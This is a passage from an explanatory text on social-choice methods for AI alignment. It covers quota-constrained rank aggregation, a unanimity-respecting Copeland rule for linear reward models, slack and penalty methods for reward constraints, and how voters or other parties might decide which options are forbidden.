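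A designer may also want quotas for the top three, the top six and so on. This is harder to analyse because the choice for the top three affects how much distance the later choices add. Ando and Yokoi prove that making each selection separately still gives the closest permitted ranking if the quotas fit together in a certain way. Quotas that require the same percentages at every length fit together in this way if the percentages work out to whole numbers. Their proof also fills a gap in an earlier proof by Diptarka Chakraborty and colleagues, where a swap meant to improve the top four could break the quota for the top two. If the quotas do not fit together, selecting step by step can miss the best ranking. With unrelated matroid constraints on three or more lengths, even finding a permitted ranking is NP-hard.

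When voters' rankings are combined under a quota, repairing the finished result may not give the permitted ranking with the fewest disagreements. Suppose the collective ranking of 23 voters must put A or C first. Their Kemeny ranking is BCA, and the closest permitted ranking is CBA, which has 33 disagreements with the voters. CAB is also permitted and has only 32.

A fast method can guarantee at most three times the minimum number of disagreements. It repairs each voter's ranking separately and keeps the repaired ranking that disagrees least with all the voters. The guarantee follows in four steps:

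1. Let R be the best permitted ranking, and let d be its distance from the nearest voter's ranking.
2. Repairing that voter's ranking changes at most d pairs, because R is itself a permitted ranking at distance d.
3. The repaired ranking is therefore at most 2d from R.
4. Every voter's ranking is at least d from R, so replacing R with the repaired ranking at most triples each voter's disagreements.

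Ando and Yokoi improve the factor to 2 + ε, for any constant ε > 0, when the quota applies to one length, and to 2.881 when quotas apply to several. These factors limit the disagreements with voters, while every ranking the algorithms return fully satisfies the quotas.

A quota makes exact answers harder to compute. With two voters and no quota, either voter's own ranking is a Kemeny ranking. But both rankings may violate a quota, and Ando and Yokoi prove that finding the best permitted ranking is NP-hard for any fixed number of voters greater than one. This holds even when the constraint only fixes how many members of each group must be at the top. With three voters, the problem is NP-hard even if each voter's ranking would be a Kemeny ranking without the quota, so the constraint alone can make the problem hard.

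With twenty alternatives, a quota adds almost no work. The dynamic programme for Kemeny's rule already finds the best order for every set of top alternatives. If the quota covers the top five, the programme can discard every set of five that breaks it and continue as before.

A quota can also be impossible to meet because voters ranked too few members of a group. *PreFAIR* (Cachel and Rundensteiner, 2024) addresses this problem when voters rank only their top choices, as hiring committees often do. If a shortlist must include four members of a group but only three appear on any ballot, no ranking built from the ballots can meet the quota. The method therefore draws on the wider pool of candidates, using data such as years of experience. The resulting shortlist meets the quota but includes at least one candidate whom no voter ranked.

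### A rule that restores unanimity

As the previous section explained, fitting a linear reward model to pooled comparisons can reverse a preference that every voter shares. Ge and colleagues designed a replacement called leximax Copeland subject to PO, where PO stands for Pareto optimality, another name for unanimity. It fills the ranking from the top:

1. Count the pairwise contests that each answer wins, which is its Copeland score, and list the pairs on which all voters agree.
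2. Go through the answers from the highest Copeland score down. For each one, test whether some weights rank it first and also order every unanimous pair correctly. The first answer to pass gets first place.
3. Fill second place in the same way, keeping the first fixed, and continue to the bottom.

Each test is a small linear program that looks for weights under which, in every pair of answers with a required order, the higher-ranked answer's reward is at least 1 above the other's. The number of tests grows at most with the square of the number of answers, so the rule is fast.

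The rule respects unanimity by construction. It also satisfies pairwise majority consistency, which means that if the majorities on all pairs form a ranking that some weights can produce, the rule returns that ranking. If a majority of voters rank an answer first, the rule does too, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose.

In the earlier example with six answers, 60% of the voters share one ranking, so the majority on every pair matches it. The rule therefore returns that ranking, which puts R2 above R1, as everyone wants. But the other 40% lose all 14 disputed pairs. Anyone who shares Hollender and Kraiczy's doubts about following every majority will see this as a large loss for the sake of correcting one pair.

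Another drawback, which Ge and colleagues report, is that two groups can separately arrive at the same ranking but get a different one when their votes are combined. A version of Kemeny's rule limited to linear rewards avoids this but violates unanimity, and imposing unanimity on it brings the problem back.

The unanimity guarantee covers only the answers in the data. In the example, weights of 1 and 2.5 put all six answers in the required order. But a new answer with features −1 and 0.35 would score 0.05 under the larger group's weights (1 and 3) and 1 under the smaller group's (−1 and 0). Both groups would prefer it to R1, which scores 0, yet the weights 1 and 2.5 give it a reward of −0.125, below R1's. Averaging the voters' own weights avoids such reversals, as does collecting comparisons that meet Hollender and Kraiczy's condition on the data.

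### Why a penalty controls only the average

Ge and colleagues assume that each voter's ranking follows from some set of weights. The rule can then always find a ranking, since any voter's own weights correctly order every pair on which all voters agree. If the assumption fails, there may be no suitable weights, in which case the rule returns nothing.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop the assumption. They give each answer a reward of

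weights × features + slack

where the slack is a separate correction for that answer. A linear program then finds the smallest total slack, ignoring signs, that lets the rewards respect every unanimous preference. The rewards also respect the majority preferences, except for some that the program drops to break cycles.

But slack exists only for answers in the data. New answers have to rely on the weights alone, which may break the constraints. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore minimize

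total slack + λ × total shortfall

A pair's shortfall is how far the weights alone fall below the required gap in rewards, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The test used votes on statements drafted by language models, from the data behind the Habermas machine. Each trial used 500 questions, with five voters ranking four statements on each. The table shows how often the weights alone reversed the preferences that the method is meant to respect.

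| Method | All preferences | Unanimous preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry model | 17.51% | 2.24% |
| Smallest slack, no penalty | 1.59% | 0.65% |
| With penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% |

This is a large improvement over the Bradley–Terry model, but most of it occurs without the penalty. The penalty adds little compared with the variation between trials. Even with the penalty, the weights reverse about one in 230 unanimous preferences.

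Some violations are unavoidable. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with one voter and four answers described by a single feature, with values −3, −2, −1 and 60. The voter ranks the answer with −1 first, then −2, 60 and −3. The feature's weight can only rank the answers from highest to lowest value or the reverse. Minimizing total slack gives a negative weight, which reverses four of the voter's six preferences. A large enough penalty makes the weight positive, which leaves two reversals, and no penalty can reduce that number.

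Even when suitable weights exist, optimizing with a finite penalty may not find them, because the penalty applies to a total. The optimizer can accept a large shortfall on one pair if that reduces smaller shortfalls on many others or saves enough slack. Similarly, penalizing violations of anonymity in Hornischer and Terzopoulou's networks in 2025 failed to eliminate the violations.

The same problem arises when a developer trains a language model to avoid C. In the earlier example, training on the 23 voters' comparisons with a strength of 1 made the model write C 37% of the time. Subtracting a penalty of 5 from C's reward cuts this to 0.4%, and a penalty of 13.3 cuts it to about one in a million. No finite penalty reduces it to zero, because training multiplies the starting probability by a positive number.

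A developer can also set a limit on the average violation rate and raise the penalty until the model meets it. The violations that remain can still be concentrated on one kind of question. Suppose the limit is 1% and one question in a hundred is about medicines. A model that gives dangerous advice on every question about medicines, and on no others, meets the limit.

A check on the output can catch much of what remains. If the model writes C 0.4% of the time and the check misses one C in a thousand, about four answers in a million will contain an undetected C. Like any rate measured in testing, this one may not hold when users search for wording that the check doesn't recognize.

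### Principles that are hard to write down

A check needs a definition of what it should block. Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) argue in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* that a simple list of feasibility conditions can't capture everything that ethics and safety require. Even a rule such as "don't lie" isn't stated in terms of a machine's actions, so the machine has to work out which statements would be lies in a given situation, and that seems to require something like general intelligence. For written answers, another fitted model usually makes this judgment, and it can be wrong.

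Greene and colleagues also describe two ways clear rules fail. Following a rule strictly can lead to an unacceptable result, and sometimes no rule covers a situation because nobody foresaw it. For example, a rule that a chatbot must never state a dose of medicine would also block the answer a parent needs when a child has swallowed some tablets. Aristotle thought a good judge should correct the law in both cases, and Greene and colleagues suggest studying how a machine might do the same.

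They raise the possibility of treating the principles as the preferences of an extra, imaginary voter, but that voter can lose. If the example had 230 voters in the same proportions, C would have 250 Borda points and B 240. One more ballot could give B at most 2 points, so C would still win. Giving the imaginary voter enough weight to win every time would turn its preferences back into a hard constraint.

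Greene and colleagues propose hard constraints for the most basic ethical "laws", together with softer rules that have priorities and can depend on the context. Where consequences are uncertain, they would limit the probability of breaking a law. For example, a car might reject any manoeuvre with more than a 0.1% chance of injuring a pedestrian. The car can apply this limit in every case, but how well it protects pedestrians depends on how accurately the car estimates the risk.

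Noothigattu and colleagues respond to the worry about complexity by arguing that principles don't need to settle every case, because the system can fall back on the vote for the rest. Designers can therefore start with the principles that are easiest to state and add others over time.

This handles cases the rules don't cover, but not cases where a rule applies when it shouldn't. If a rule wrongly removes the best option, the vote can't bring it back. Rules can also remove every option, as a strict rule against killing would in a Moral Machine dilemma where every outcome kills someone, so the designer also has to decide which rules to relax. And a new principle can change the choice between options it allows. Under Kemeny's rule, the 23 voters choose B when C is available, but A if a principle removes C before the vote. A designer who adds a principle should therefore rerun past decisions,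 including those in which the forbidden option didn't win.

### Who decides what is forbidden

The voters can help to set the constraint if the designer asks them what they find acceptable as well as what they prefer. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study how to turn such answers into a list of options that have society's consent. The list can contain any number of options, including none, and a later decision picks one of them. They give three reasons to exclude an option:

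- Too few people accept it.
- It imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority.
- A clearly better option is available, for example one that everybody accepts when some people reject this one.

The simplest method is to exclude every option accepted by less than a threshold share of voters, but whoever sets the threshold can determine the winner. Suppose each of the 23 voters finds only their last choice unacceptable, so 12 accept A, 15 accept B and 19 accept C. A threshold of 50% keeps all three. At 60%, A is excluded and B beats C by 13 votes to 10. At 70%, only C remains.

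To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues let a group with a share s of the voters block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and they all prefer more than a share 1 − s of the alternatives to it. With three alternatives, more than a third of the voters can block an option they all rank last. The 11 voters who rank A last (48%) can block A, and the 8 who rank B last (35%) are just enough to block B. The 4 who rank C last (17%) cannot block C, so only C remains.

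This protection depends on the list of alternatives. If someone adds an option D that all 23 voters rank last and find unacceptable, the 11 opponents of A prefer only two of the four alternatives to it, or 50%, and they need more than 52% to block it. They can no longer block A, and the opponents of B can no longer block B, so both options become acceptable again. Thresholds avoid this problem because they judge each option separately. Dong and colleagues prove that thresholds are the only methods that judge options separately while also treating all voters equally, treating options that everyone views alike in the same way, and never excluding an option because more people accept it.

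Thresholds, however, can't distinguish scattered objections from those of a united minority. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise in which a minority's power to block an option depends on how many people accept that option. To cover all three reasons, they add a test for clearly better options. On five datasets, including political elections and ethical evaluations of AI, the methods that could violate one of the three principles in theory also did so in practice.

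Under the answers assumed here, the voters would never forbid C, since more of them accept it than accept either other option. A ban on C would have to come from someone else, such as a legislature, a court or the developer. Such a ban might be justified, because C could harm people who have no vote. At 412 Food Rescue, for instance, the people who ate the donated food had no models of their own, so a method based only on the participants' consent would not have counted their objections.
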